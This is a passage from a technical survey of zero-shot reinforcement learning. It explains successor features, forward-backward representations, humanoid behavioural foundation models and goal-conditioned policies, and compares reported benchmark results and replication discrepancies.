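where π_z is the policy that picks the action with the highest ψ · z. When a user arrives, the system fits w by regression, enters it as z and acts, with no further training.

These methods assume that users share one environment, but people's offices differ. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) treat the environment the same way as the objective. They write the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known features and give those weights to the network as well. They trained on four versions of a 3-by-4 grid, which differed in how often the agent slipped sideways and in the penalty for each step, and tested on 620 combinations of the two. Their agent chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for a universal successor feature network trained on the same four versions.

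Their bound shows that changes in the environment are harder to handle than changes in the reward, because a mismatch in the transition probabilities carries an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Every stored policy must also come from a similar environment, because any of them can determine the next action. In the experiment, the researchers made the task easier by giving the agent the true weights for both the reward and the environment.

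### Where the features come from

*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes universal successor features as one of the most popular frameworks for zero-shot reinforcement learning. Several of the methods that use them differ in their choice of features, which determines whose objectives the system can represent.

A developer can write the features by hand, as with coffee and mail. This keeps the weights easy to understand, but the developer has to guess what people will care about.

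A system can also learn features from the rewards of earlier tasks. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) showed that it can instead use those rewards directly as the features. If the earlier rewards are all weighted sums of some hidden features, and enough of them are independent, then the hidden features are also weighted sums of the rewards, so the rewards can express any objective that the hidden features can. Applied to individuals, this would express a newcomer's objective as a blend of earlier users' objectives. Each entry of ψ would be the value of a stored policy to one of those earlier users. A newcomer whose objective is not close to any such blend would be badly represented.

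Without rewards, the features have to come from the environment. Some methods look for features that make the agent's behaviours diverse. Another common choice is Laplacian features, the functions that change least, on average, from one step to the next (excluding the constant function). In a building with two wings joined by a corridor, the first such feature would be close to −1 in one wing and +1 in the other. Forward-backward representations, the subject of the next section, learn their features together with the predictions.

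Ollivier asked which features give users the most reward. He considered three kinds of random objective: a random score for every state and action, a single random goal, and a random number of rewards in random places. The same features were optimal for all three. They are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most. Formally, for a given size of reward, they maximise the size of the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions that a reference policy would take in the same state.

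When actions have certain outcomes and γ is close to 1, the answer takes a simple form. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the reference policy and Δ = I − γP, where I is the identity matrix. The best d features are the d largest eigenfunctions of

Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*

where * means, roughly, the same operation with time running backwards. Laplacian features are the smallest eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ*. The two agree only if movement in the environment is equally likely in both directions, which never holds for a body with momentum. Still, Laplacian and forward-backward features come closest to the optimum among the methods that Touati and colleagues compared, which may be why those two performed best.

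The proof assumes very strong behaviour cloning, with a penalty like BREEZE's for departing from the reference policy but a very large weight T in place of 1/β. The result holds up to an error that shrinks as 1/T². With such a large weight, users get very little of what they ask for. For example, in the records where 90% of choices led to the garden and 10% to the workshop, if the workshop is worth 10 to a user and the garden nothing, an agent with T = 100 picks the workshop 11% of the time. Ollivier says it is unclear how far the result extends to weaker penalties, and he gives no algorithm for learning the features. Real people's objectives are also unlikely to look like random noise.

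Another of his results gives developers a reason not to compare sets of features by checking how well the predicted values satisfy their own recursion. For random scores or random goals, the average squared error on this test equals the number of state-action pairs minus the number of features, whatever the features are. The successor features satisfy their recursion exactly, so the only error left is the part of the reward that the features can't express.

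### Objectives outside the feature span

If no w reproduces a user's reward, the system can still use the closest fit, as Di Ventura and colleagues note. The 2018 paper by Barreto and colleagues extends the second theorem to this case:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (distance from r to the fitted reward + distance from the fitted reward to the nearest trained one + ε)

Here the distance between two reward functions is their largest difference on any step. Storing more policies can reduce the second term, but reducing the first requires better features.

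The closest fit can also be misleading. Suppose a user of the office robot values each letter at 0.3 and assigns a penalty of 1 each time the robot enters a nursery, but there is no nursery feature. In the steps this user scored, the robot delivered 40% of the letters in the nursery and no coffee there, and it never delivered coffee and a letter together. Regression then gives mail a weight of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the robot stops delivering mail, even though it could have brought every letter by another route. If the user had valued each letter at 1, the fitted weight would be 0.6, and the robot would keep delivering mail through the nursery.

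Not everything outside the span matters, though. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, work out the cost of dropping features in terms of decisions rather than rewards. (The name stands for Spectral Universal Advantage Features.) They compute an action's immediate reward directly and compress only its delayed effects, which they break down into patterns of future visits. Each pattern i has a strength σᵢ, which measures how much the current action can shift future visits along it. Each user has a coefficient cᵢ, which measures how closely the reward follows the pattern. If the system drops some patterns, the average squared error in the advantage is exactly

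(γ/(1 − γ))² × Σ σᵢ² cᵢ², summing over the dropped patterns

If the robot's choices can barely change how often it ends up in the nursery, σ is small and leaving out the nursery causes little error. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the typical error is 0.9 for σ = 0.1 and 0.09 for σ = 0.01.

The system has to choose the patterns before it knows anyone's coefficients, so Tang and colleagues keep those with the largest σ. They prove that this choice is best both on average over random rewards and in the worst case. For a reward that depends only on the state, any overlap with the retained patterns guarantees an improvement on the recorded behaviour, provided the policy stays close to that behaviour. With no overlap, the predicted advantage of every action is zero, so the soft version of their policy gives the user only the behaviour already in the records.

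Tang and colleagues tested the features on three small environments and set aside some rewards as unlike the rest. The table shows how much of the gap between the recorded behaviour and the optimal policy each method closed. TD-JEPA learns by predicting future states in compressed form.

| Environment and rewards | SUAF | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, familiar | 77% | 93% | 99% |
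| Grid world, set aside | 87% | 47% | 45% |
| Four rooms, familiar | 51% | 77% | 90% |
| Four rooms, set aside | 64% | 39% | 35% |
| Taxi, familiar | 26% | −23% | −4% |
| Taxi, set aside | 30% | 9% | 1% |

SUAF did worse than both competing methods on the familiar rewards in two of the three environments. It did best on the unusual rewards in all three, by a wide margin, but in the taxi environment, where the agent has to collect and deliver a passenger, it still closed less than a third of the gap.

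The advantage mostly disappears on simulated robots. SUAF had the highest average on held-out rewards in all four continuous environments. But on the two-legged walker it led a one-step version of the forward-backward method by only 271.5 to 270, with a spread of 25 to 31 points between runs. On the walker's full set of four tasks, it came second to ICVF, 445 to 619.

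## Forward-backward representations for rewards not known in advance

Successor features require developers to choose features, and so to guess what users will care about. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021, instead learn the features and the predictions together. The only training criterion is how well the two reproduce the successor measure (the discounted visit counts). A compressed model still can't represent every objective, though, and what it leaves out depends on the data and on assumptions built into the training.

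### Factoring the visit counts

The method learns two functions, each of which returns a list of d numbers. The forward function F(s, a, z) describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for task vector z. The backward function B(s′) describes state s′ as a destination. Their dot product approximates the visit counts:

M_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

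Here M_z is the table of discounted visits under the policy for z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. The policy itself comes from F:

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z

To find an action's value for a user, put the first formula into Q = M r. F doesn't depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = average of B(s) × r(s) over the data

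When a user supplies a reward function, the system evaluates it on a sample of stored states, multiplies each state's reward by B of that state, and averages the results to get z_r. If the user names a target state instead, z_r is B of that state. The system then follows the policy for z = z_r, with no planning or further training.

That policy always takes the action with the highest value, computed from the policy's own future visits. Another round of policy improvement would not change it, so it is optimal. If the factorisation is exact, the system therefore returns an optimal policy for every reward function. The model holds a family of Ms, indexed by z.

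Touati and colleagues show that F also contains the successor features of B after a fixed linear rescaling. The method therefore belongs to the family in the previous section, except that training produces its features.

### The training loss

Each training step uses a recorded step from s to s₁ under action a, a second state s′ drawn from anywhere in the data, and a task vector z. The loss is

average of [F(s, a, z) · B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z) · B̄(s′)]² − 2 × average of F(s, a, z) · B(s₁)

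The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which training treats as constants so that the target does not shift with every update.

The first term enforces the recursion for visits, leaving out an arrival on the next step. The expected visits to s′ from the current state should equal γ times those from the next state. The second term accounts for that arrival by raising the prediction for s₁, the state the agent reached. Both terms come from squaring the gap between the two sides of the full recursion, which also produces the factor 2 and a constant that training can ignore. With only the first term, the networks could minimise the loss by setting F and B to zero everywhere.

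Another term keeps the features in B uncorrelated and of similar size, because otherwise the networks could double F and halve B without changing any prediction. For robots with continuous actions, a separate policy network learns to output the action that maximises F · z.

There are no users during pretraining, so the system has to generate its own task vectors. In the implementation that *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* describes, half of them point in random directions and half are rescaled values of B at recorded states. The second half in effect train the system to reach states already in the data.

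In the first broad test, in 2022, Touati and colleagues compared the forward-backward method with successor features built from ten kinds of state features, on 13 simulated control tasks and several exploratory datasets. With a good dataset, the forward-backward policies reached 85% of the score of an ordinary agent trained on the same data with the task's reward. Laplacian features came close, while features from autoencoders, next-state prediction, curiosity or diversity gave inconsistent results. The forward-backward method does badly when the dataset has poor coverage, as discussed in the section on data.

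### Humanoid robots and human movement

A behavioural foundation model is a control model that learns without rewards and returns a policy when given a task vector. The most ambitious ones control humanoid bodies. These models learn very little from random practice because most of the joint movements a humanoid can make cause it to fall.

FB-CPR (Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) handled this for simulated characters. It extends the forward-backward method by having the agent gather its own experience in a simulator and by using motion-capture recordings to pull all of its policies towards human movement. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a physical robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. They trained the policy in thousands of parallel simulations, varying the masses of the robot's parts, the friction and the sensor noise so that the policy would not depend on the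 details of one simulator.

For each task vector, the policy maximises a sum of three parts:

F(s, a, z) · z + λ_D × Q_D(s, a, z) + λ_R × Q_R(s, a, z)

The first part is the objective that z encodes. Q_R adds up future penalties for things that could damage the robot, such as driving a joint to its limit. Q_D adds up future rewards for moving like a person. The constants λ_D and λ_R set how much Q_D and Q_R count.

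The reward for human-like movement comes from a discriminator, a network that takes a state and a task vector and estimates the probability D that the state came from the recordings rather than the robot's own practice. For a recorded clip, the task vector is the average of B over the clip. The robot receives a reward of D/(1 − D) at every step. If the discriminator is accurate, this ratio equals how many times as common the combination of state and task vector is in the recordings as in the robot's practice. A combination that is three times as common in the recordings gives a reward of 3, and one that never occurs there gives 0.

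This reward applies whatever the user asks for. It directs exploration towards the small set of movements that keep a humanoid on its feet, so FB-CPR does not need a dataset that covers everything. But it also adds a preference that no user stated. Li and colleagues' recordings consist of 40 clips, each several minutes long. If a user's objective is best served by a movement that nobody made in those clips, the user will get a compromise between that objective and resemblance to the recordings, and the developer sets the balance by choosing λ_D.

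Li and colleagues demonstrated motion tracking, reaching poses and following reward functions on the physical robot, all with the same networks. The robot also recovered from large pushes. In simulation, the deployable policy, which had only what the robot's sensors report, performed worse than an idealised policy that had complete information about the robot's state and faced no random variation.

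| Policy and test | Tracking error | Pose error | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised policy | 1.07 | 1.03 | 299 |
| Deployable policy, same simulator with variation | 1.10 | 1.14 | 222 |
| Deployable policy, different simulator with variation | 1.08 | 1.10 | 207 |

Tracking barely gets worse, but the score on reward functions drops by 26% in the first simulator and 31% in the second. This score matters most for serving individuals because reward functions are the most flexible way for a person to state an objective. The pose error rose from 1.10 to 1.47 on poses from a different motion collection.

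If the policy for a task vector performs poorly, Li and colleagues can improve it by trying nearby vectors in the simulator and keeping the best one. This leaves the networks unchanged, but the result is no longer zero-shot.

### Objectives that a short task vector can't express

The optimality guarantee assumes an exact factorisation. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* proves that this requires at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. If the value of every action in every state is known, subtracting γ times the expected value at the next step from the current value recovers the reward, so two different reward functions never produce the same values. But if a task vector has fewer numbers than there are state-action pairs, some reward functions have to share a vector. If rewards depend only on the state, one dimension per state is enough.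 A robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many dimensions, while the paper's experiments use 50 or 128.

Take an agent that can enter a garden, a workshop or a studio, and then stays there forever. With γ = 0.9, each choice leads to 10 discounted visits. The data spend a third of their time in each room, and the model has only two features. Training might produce this:

| Room | B(room) | F(entering the room) |
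|---|---|---|
| Garden | (3, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Workshop | (0, 3) | (0, 10) |
| Studio | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The predicted number of visits to the garden is 10 × 3 × 1/3 = 10, which is correct, and the prediction for the workshop is correct too. But a user's task vector now contains only their scores for the garden and the workshop. Someone who cares only about the studio gets the vector (0, 0), the same as someone who cares about nothing. The predicted value of every choice is then 0, so the agent picks one arbitrarily. Someone who scores the garden 0.3 and the studio 1 gets the vector (0.3, 0), so the agent goes to the garden, which is worth 3 to this user, instead of the studio, which is worth 10.

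The paper shows that such errors have no upper limit. If the user scores the studio at 1, the model underestimates its value by 10, and if they score it at 1,000, by 10,000. The error grows only because the scores do. The more serious problem is that the model captures none of this person's objective, whatever scale they use.

A different pair of features would have served everyone. Let B be three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, one for each room, and let F for entering a room be 20 times that room's arrow. The predicted value of entering the garden then works out as

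10 × (garden score − average of the three scores)

and likewise for the other rooms. These values are wrong, but they put the rooms in the right order for every possible user. The only objective that disappears is to score all three rooms equally, and a person with that objective loses nothing. The model even predicts −3.3 visits to the rooms that the agent doesn't enter, which is absurd as a prediction and harmless as a guide to action.

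Both versions reproduce the visit table with the same total squared error, so training on this loss doesn't favor the second. The theorem concerns exact values, but a good decision requires only that they be in the right order, so a short task vector can still produce good decisions for everyone in a small environment like this one. With 50 features and a continuous world, though, some objectives that matter will share a vector, and a developer can't tell which ones from the training loss alone.

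### The assumption of white noise

When several reward functions share a task vector, the system has to use one policy for all of them. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that the policy that does best on average is the one that is optimal for the mean of those reward functions, weighted by how likely each is. Computing that mean requires assuming a prior, a probability distribution over the objectives that users may bring.

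The standard method for successor features projects the user's reward onto the system's features and acts optimally for the projection. It doesn't explicitly assume a prior over rewards, but Ollivier proves that it is optimal on average under a white-noise prior, in which each state's reward is independent of every other state's. The result also holds for forward-backward representations when F is perfectly trained. When it isn't, the policies can be suboptimal, and Ollivier suggests training them directly on the projected rewards.

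In the example with the table, suppose a user scores the garden −0.5 and the workshop −1. Under white noise, these scores give no information about the studio, so the best guess for its score is 0, and the agent goes there. But perhaps people who dislike workshops tend to dislike studios too, and a better guess would be −0.8. If that guess is right, the studio is worth −8 to this user, and the agent should have chosen the garden, which is worth −5.

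Ollivier includes white noise because it is about as uninformative as a prior can be. But under this prior, a cup standing 10 centimetres from the edge of a table and the same cup at 11 centimetres get unrelated scores. A wish to keep every floor in the house clean gives similar scores to huge numbers of similar states, which is extremely unlikely under the prior. A developer who relies on it uses the model's limited capacity to prepare for objectives that hardly anyone has.

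Ollivier gives training algorithms for other priors. One makes scores vary smoothly, so that states which follow each other get similar scores. Another places a few targets at random and gives each a random weight. Developers can mix priors by alternating between them from one training step to the next, and Ollivier argues that a mixture has the best chance of covering what users want. He also warns that training on white-noise or smooth rewards alone can produce unexpectedly narrow features. Developers still have to choose which priors to use, and a prior that favors smooth scores will serve people with smooth objectives better than people with a few sharply defined targets.

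Because of the averaging, the best policy also treats the mean as if it were certain, which a cautious user might not like. If half of the people who share a task vector score the studio at 1 and the other half at −1, the mean is 0, so the agent will enter the studio whenever the other rooms look slightly bad, even though the studio might be terrible. Ollivier notes that the result changes if the training objective also accounts for variation between the reward functions.

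Some wishes don't fit this scheme. Suppose someone wants the agent to choose between the garden and the workshop at random, with equal probability. A reward function that scores both places 1 makes this one of many equally good policies, and a rule that picks the highest-valued action may send the agent to the garden every time. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that even exact representations may fail to return a uniformly random policy when that policy is optimal. It extends the method to general utilities, objectives that depend on the whole pattern of visits rather than on a sum of scores for individual visits.

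### Does the training settle?

F predicts the visits of the policy that maximises F · z, so each update to F can change the behaviour that F is supposed to predict.

A standard proof shows that learning converges for an ordinary Q-function under a fixed policy. Applying the recursion to any two estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating the recursion therefore brings every starting estimate toward the same answer.

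*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* shows that this proof fails here, using two models with identical predictions. Rotating any F and B by the same angle leaves every dot product F · B unchanged, so the gap between the original and rotated models is zero. Their policies differ, however, because z hasn't rotated. In the example with the table, a quarter turn moves F for entering the garden from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Given the vector (0, 1), the original model sends the agent to the workshop and the rotated one sends it to the garden. In an environment where later choices matter, the next application of the recursion follows these different policies and can produce different predictions. The gap can therefore grow from zero, so the recursion does not always shrink gaps. The paper leaves open whether training still settles.

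To test it, the researchers used the fact that a correct F does not change when a user doubles all their scores or adds the same constant to each, because the best policy stays the same. This matters for serving individuals, because one person may use only the top of a rating scale while another uses all of it. Rescaling every task vector to a fixed length removes the effect of the doubling, but not of the added constant.

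Their test environment has three states and three actions. From the first state, the agent can stay or move to either of the others, where it then remains. The researchers gave the model nine dimensions, one for each state-action pair, so that an exact solution was possible. They also calculated the true visit counts instead of estimating them from samples. After 100,000 updates, the forward-backward model still had a squared error of about 0.04 in its visit ratios and 0.0001 on the rescaling test. Changing the learning rate, the form of the networks or how strictly the policy picks the best action did not remove the problem, which also appeared in a ring of five states.

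These errors are small, and the learned policies were close to optimal. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm doesn't reach the exact solution even under ideal conditions, but it gives little reason to think users would notice.

### One round of improvement

The same paper proposes one-step FB, which removes the circularity. F no longer takes z as an input, and the loss uses the next action in the data instead of the one the policy would choose. F and B then describe only the fixed behaviour that produced the data. The task vector z is used only when the agent acts, to choose the action that maximises F(s, a) · z. In the three-state test, all errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 updates. The comparison is somewhat tilted in the method's favour, because matching a fixed table is much easier than finding the best policy for every reward.

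The drawback is that the agent gets only one round of policy improvement, the same limitation that left the agent sitting on a bench in the opening section. The researchers tested whether this matters in ten domains, each with four or five tasks. The table's first three rows are returns out of 1,000, the fourth is a return out of 250, and the rest are success rates in per cent. ICVF and HILP learn from how states lead to one another, using target states.

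| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Robot arm, reaching | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (HILP) |
| Maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 (ICVF) |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (HILP) |
| Drawer, window and cube | 6 | 8 | 19 (HILP) |
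| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 (TD-JEPA) |
| Drawer, window and cube, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 (TD-JEPA) |

One-step FB beat the original in eight domains and lost in two. The paper reports the average gain as 24% in one place and as a factor of 1.4 in another. Both versions do poorly at handling objects. A 3% success rate at moving a cube is too low to be useful, and HILP succeeded ten times as often. The researchers suspect that the problem is the reward, which marks only the target and so reduces the task vector to a single value of B, whereas HILP and ICVF learn a kind of distance to the target.

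They also tuned several settings separately for each domain, but someone deploying a model for unknown users has no test scores to tune against.

A replication raises a more serious doubt. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran one-step FB from its released code and compared its scores with those in the TD-JEPA paper for the original method.

| Domain | Original, first paper | One-step FB, first paper | Original, TD-JEPA paper | One-step FB, rerun |
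|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 812 | 129 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 673 | 364 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 596 | 314 |

The two sets of experiments rank the original method and one-step FB in opposite order. In the first paper, the original method scored at most half of what the other laboratory got from it, which made the one-step version look good by comparison. On the four-legged robot, one-step FB scored 645 in one set of experiments and 314 in the other. The datasets and settings were not identical, so neither result refutes the other. But the gap between two implementations of one method is larger than most gaps between methods, so it would be rash to conclude that the simpler algorithm is better in practice, or that the original's trouble with convergence hurts its performance much.

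### Predicting features instead of visits

TD-JEPA, which predicts future states in compressed form, uses two encoders. One, φ, describes the current state, and the other, ψ, describes the states that the agent reaches. A predictor T learns to satisfy

T(φ(s), a, z) ≈ ψ(s₁) + γ T(φ(s₁), π_z(s₁), z)

so that T estimates the successor features of ψ under the policy for z. A mirror-image loss swaps the two encoders, so each of them learns by predicting the other, and an extra term prevents them from shrinking to a constant. When a user arrives, the system fits z by regression on ψ. Regularized latent dynamics prediction, or RLDP, which the section on data introduced, is simpler still, because it looks only one step ahead.

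Yao and colleagues compare these methods, including their own, ABI, on 13 datasets. The first score is the average return on four simulated bodies, and the second is the average success rate in reaching targets in mazes and manipulation tasks.

| Method | Simulated bodies | Reaching targets |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 648 | 39.0% |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 38.0% |
| RLDP | 610 | 27.1% |
| One-step FB, rerun | 216 | 14.1% |
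| ABI | 655 | 38.6% |

The scores of the first three methods come from TD-JEPA's developers. When Yao and colleagues ran TD-JEPA themselves, its success rate on targets was 30.3%, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful here. Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a maze with exploratory data, the forward-backward method succeeded 52% of the time and TD-JEPA 20%. On the task with a drawer, a window and a cube, TD-JEPA led by 38% to 13%. A developer who has to choose a method before knowing what users want can't identify a safe one from these results.

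ABI, short for Actor-Free Behavior-Induced Representations, goes further than one-step FB by training no policy for task vectors. It predicts what follows from a whole sequence of actions, assuming that the agent afterwards behaves as in the records. A separate network, trained only to imitate the records, proposes sequences of eight actions. The system scores 16 of these sequences for the user's objective, carries out the first action of the best one, and repeats. On the target-reaching tasks, this raised the success rate from 3.0% for the imitator alone to 38.6%. On the simulated bodies, where the system also adjusted the proposals to improve their scores, the return rose from 58 to 655.

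Longer sequences help with the bench problem. A sequence that includes both steps, from the hall to the start and on into the workshop, has the correct value of 9. Yao and colleagues also explain why inaccurate scores can still be useful. Assuming recorded behaviour after the sequence ends introduces an error into every candidate's score, but only the part of the error that differs between candidates can change their order. Discounting multiplies that part by γ^H, where H is the sequence length. With γ = 0.98 and eight actions, the factor is 0.85, so most of the benefit has to come from candidates that end in similar situations.

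However, the system can choose only among proposals. When the task was to move two cubes, the imitator never succeeded, with or without ABI's help. Adjusting the proposals could in principle get around this limit. It helped with broad exploratory data, but with narrow data it lowered the average success rate from 38.6% to 23.3%.

### When people's environments differ

Like successor features, forward-backward models assume that all users share one environment. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the environment varies. Their first environment is a grid of 81 cells whose arrangement the researchers can shuffle. Reward-free models trained on one arrangement adapted to new rewards within a few attempts, but models trained on several failed, because a policy that can't distinguish between the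 arrangements learns a compromise between all of them.

The researchers then trained versions of BFM-Zero to track human movements on the G1 in simulation, with and without varying wind and gravity. Under familiar conditions, the average joint error was 117 for the model trained without variation and 133 for the one trained with it. Adding a network that infers the current conditions from recent experience reduced the error of the model trained with variation to 122. Under conditions outside the training range, the errors were 195 without variation, 152 with it, and 146 with the added network. Training with variation therefore made the model more robust but less accurate in familiar conditions, and the added network recovered most of the lost accuracy.

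The full system, MetaBFM, also trains on some known reward functions alongside the reward-free objective. It matches conventional training on those tasks and can still adapt to other rewards. Training on known rewards partly gives up the separation between prediction and reward, because developers again choose some of the objectives used in training.

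## Policies that take a goal as input

MetaBFM trains partly on reward functions that its developers choose. Goal-conditioned learning also trains on known rewards, but developers don't have to come up with them, because each state in the data can serve as a goal, with a reward for reaching it. Training produces a single policy π(s, g) that takes the current state s and a target state g and returns an action. A user specifies an objective by choosing g.

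### One value function for every target

In a common version of the goal reward, the agent receives 1 when it first reaches g and nothing at any other time. If an arrival after T steps counts as γ^T, the value of a state is

V(s, g) = expected value of γ^T

A universal value function is a network that takes the goal as an input alongside the state, so it can return values for every goal. Di Ventura and colleagues call this a direct method because the network outputs the value of the best behaviour itself, whereas successor features and forward-backward representations compute that value from separate parts. The task vector is the goal state.

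When actions have certain outcomes, the best value is just a distance in another form. With γ = 0.9, a target three steps away is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, and the logarithm to base 0.9 gives back the 3. Shortest distances obey the triangle inequality: going from s to g takes no longer than going from s to w and then from w to g. As Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, point out, this becomes a product for values:

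V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

A system that can get from the hall to the start, and from the start to the workshop, already has a lower bound on the value of getting from the hall to the workshop.

The first two of the three users who scored the garden and the workshop in the opening section can now use the same policy, one by naming the garden as the goal and the other by naming the workshop. Anyone else who wants a single end state can use it too.

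### Learning from failed attempts

An agent told to reach a distant state gets no reward until it arrives by chance, which may take a very long time. Hindsight relabelling lets it learn from attempts that miss the target. Suppose the agent sets out from the hall for the workshop but ends up in the garden. It gets a reward of 0, but the same steps would have succeeded if the garden had been the target. The system therefore stores them again with the garden as the target, and learns that entering the garden from the start is worth 0.9 and that walking from the hall to the start is worth 0.81. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 as hindsight experience replay.

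A policy that takes a goal as input can be trained equally well on recorded data. A recording of 100 steps contains 5,050 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is an example of reaching the later state from the earlier one.

### Learning which states follow

Contrastive learning turns the same pairs into a guessing game. In the version that Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, use, one network turns a state and action into a list of numbers and another does the same for a target. The score f(s, a, g) is higher the closer the two lists are. Training presents a state and action together with one state that came later in the same recording and several from other recordings. It minimises

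−log [ exp f(s, a, true later state) / sum of exp f(s, a, g) over all the candidates ]

If the true later state scores 2 and two decoys score 0, the fraction is e²/(e² + 2), or 79%. Training pushes it towards 100%. A policy network then learns to choose the action with the highest score for the user's target.

To succeed at this task, the networks have to learn how often g follows a given action relative to how often it appears in the data overall. This ratio is the successor measure divided by the data's share of g, which F · B also approximates in a forward-backward model. With a fixed dataset, the scores describe where the recorded behaviour leads, so the method can improve the policy only once and can make the same mistake as the agent on the bench. An agent that keeps practising with its improved policy can improve it further.

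### How often the policies arrive

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) has become a standard test of goal-reaching from recorded data, with 85 datasets from simulated robots and a drawing program. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five targets per task. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value of the best recorded behaviour. In HIQL, an upper policy proposes a nearby subgoal and a lower policy tries to reach it.

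| Task | Implicit Q-learning | Contrastive | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 34 | 83 | 91 |
| Same size of maze, with random teleporters | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Large maze, short recordings only | 7 | 11 | 67 |
| Giant maze | 0 | 16 | 65 |
| Giant maze, short recordings only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 68 | 19 | 15 |
| Robot arm, four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
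| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 95 | 3 | 12 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

No method does well on every task. In the rows with short recordings, each recording covers at most four cells of the maze, so the agent has to join several to make a route. The contrastive method, which makes only one round of improvement, mostly fails to do this. The teleporters send the agent to a random exit, and one of the exits is a dead end. They reduce HIQL's performance most because it learns only the values of states, and Park and colleagues explain that such methods treat lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them. When a humanoid had to navigate a maze from images alone, no method succeeded more than 1% of the time.

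Jeon and Lee's later method, DCRL, makes long routes much more manageable by repeatedly halving a recorded route until only single steps remain. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first, then multiplies them to get the values of longer pieces. A route of 1,024 steps therefore needs ten rounds of multiplication, whereas an ordinary recursion passes its errors along a chain of about a thousand steps. A second training objective joins pieces of different recordings to find shorter routes. When the researchers reversed the order of learning, success in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

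DCRL was compared with 13 other methods on five very long tasks, using datasets of 100 million to a billion steps. Among the earlier methods, SHARSA, which is hierarchical, had the best average.

| Task | DCRL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 93% | 42% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 87% | 55% |
| Four cubes | 37% | 74% |
| Eight cubes | 5% | 15% |

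The cube tasks take fewer steps than the humanoid maze, so something other than length makes them hard, but Jeon and Lee don't identify it. On CALVIN, a test in which a robot arm must complete four household subtasks in a row, DCRL finished all four 8% of the time, compared with 3% for the best hierarchical method. DCRL also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, because when outcomes are random, the expected value of a product may not equal the product of the expected values.

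*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps HIQL's two levels but replaces the upper policy with a generative model trained on the recordings. On the standard datasets, the method reached the target in the giant maze 69% of the time with the four-legged robot and 66% with the humanoid, compared with 58% and 5% for HIQL in the same experiments. It succeeded only 15% of the time when the four-legged robot had to push a ball through a medium maze, and 13% on the 3 × 3 puzzle. The comparison leaves out implicit Q-learning, which had solved that puzzle 95% of the time in Park and colleagues' tests.

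The generative model proposes a subgoal w with probability proportional to

recorded share of w × (value of w for reaching g)^ω

so habit multiplies the user's wish, much as it did in BREEZE. The developer sets ω. In the giant maze with the four-legged robot, success was 46% at ω = 1, 69% at 3 and 27% at 10, where the model often proposed subgoals that the lower policy couldn't reach.

Wang and colleagues used deeper networks for agents that gather their own experience. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time agents spent near the target by 2 to 5 in robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 in some humanoid tasks. Performance often improved in jumps as the networks got deeper. A humanoid threw itself towards the target with a 4-layer network, walked with 16 layers, and learned to vault over a wall in its way with 256.

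*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports that in a hard maze, a 2-layer contrastive agent that learns from sequences of three actions did about as well as a 16-layer agent that learns from single actions, so depth isn't the only way to improve performance. Depth also didn't make up for poor data. A deep network trained on records of a shallow agent's exploration did as badly as a shallow network. On OGBench's fixed datasets, 4 layers often worked best, which is discouraging for a shared model built from existing records.

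### What a target state leaves out

Nobody told the humanoid whether vaulting the wall was acceptable, and a target state gives no way to say so.

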